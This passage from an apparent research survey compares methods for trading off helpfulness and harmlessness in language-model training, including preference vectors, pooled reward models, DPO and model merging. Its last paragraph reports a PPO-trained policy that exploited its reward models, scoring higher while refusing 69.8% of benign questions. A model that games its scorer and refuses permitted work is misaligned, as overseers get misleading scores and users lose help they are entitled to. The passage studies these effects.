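Adding vectors for further criteria somewhat affected scores on the existing ones. On Llama 3.2 3B, a vector for psychological support raised the score for that quality from −1.92 to 6.49, while helpfulness fell from 1.39 to 1.04 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.91. An honesty vector raised helpfulness to 2.27 but slightly lowered harmlessness. A developer can add a new vector without retraining the old ones, but has to check the old criteria again.

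### An outward shift or a move along the line

Later results also conflict. BSO, a method from 2026, reportedly moved the frontier outwards compared with Safe RLHF and two other safety-training methods, SACPO and SafeDPO, on models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. A 2026 study of tool-using agents found that training for both aims only moved policies along a single trade-off line ($R^2 = 0.77$).

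An $R^2$ of 0.77 means the line accounts for 77% of the variation between results. The remaining 23% could be noise or include small outward shifts, so the agent study doesn't rule out a better training method. An improvement on models this small also may not carry over to larger ones. Larger reward models generally lost less accuracy from pooling, and the same could be true of policies. An agent's harmful actions may also be harder to separate from useful ones than harmful sentences are, since the same tool often serves both purposes.

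### What carries over to reward models

The lesson about mixing ratios carries over best to reward models because, under ideal training, DPO on pooled comparisons produces the same policy as a pooled reward model with the same penalty strength. Corrado and colleagues found that equal shares more than doubled a pooled policy's AlpacaEval score, so a reward-model study that tries a single ratio provides little evidence about pooling in general. Combined labels could carry over too. A developer could fit one reward model to BFPO's targets, and it would learn to reward helpfulness only in safe responses.

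The large gap between DPO and IPO probably doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning with a reward model. DPO restrains the policy only through the responses in its dataset, whereas reinforcement learning applies the KL penalty to whatever the policy generates. If a reward model's score gaps are too large, the developer can partly compensate with a stronger penalty.

Results on merging don't carry over directly either, because averaging parameters is different from adding scores. Going from an even average to one that gave the helpfulness specialist three-quarters of the weight lowered the Toxigen score from 100% to 78%. Changing the weights in a sum of two reward scores might change the policy more gradually or more abruptly.

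DPO also avoids the most serious problem with reward models. It never scores the policy's new responses, so the policy can't learn to exploit a scorer's errors. These experiments therefore can't show whether two reward models are easier or harder to exploit than one. A result from Liang and colleagues suggests how much exploitation could matter. When they rebuilt their preference vectors using PPO and reward models instead of DPO, the models they used as evaluators scored the new Llama 3.1 8B policy higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but it refused 69.8% of benign questions, up from 10.1%.
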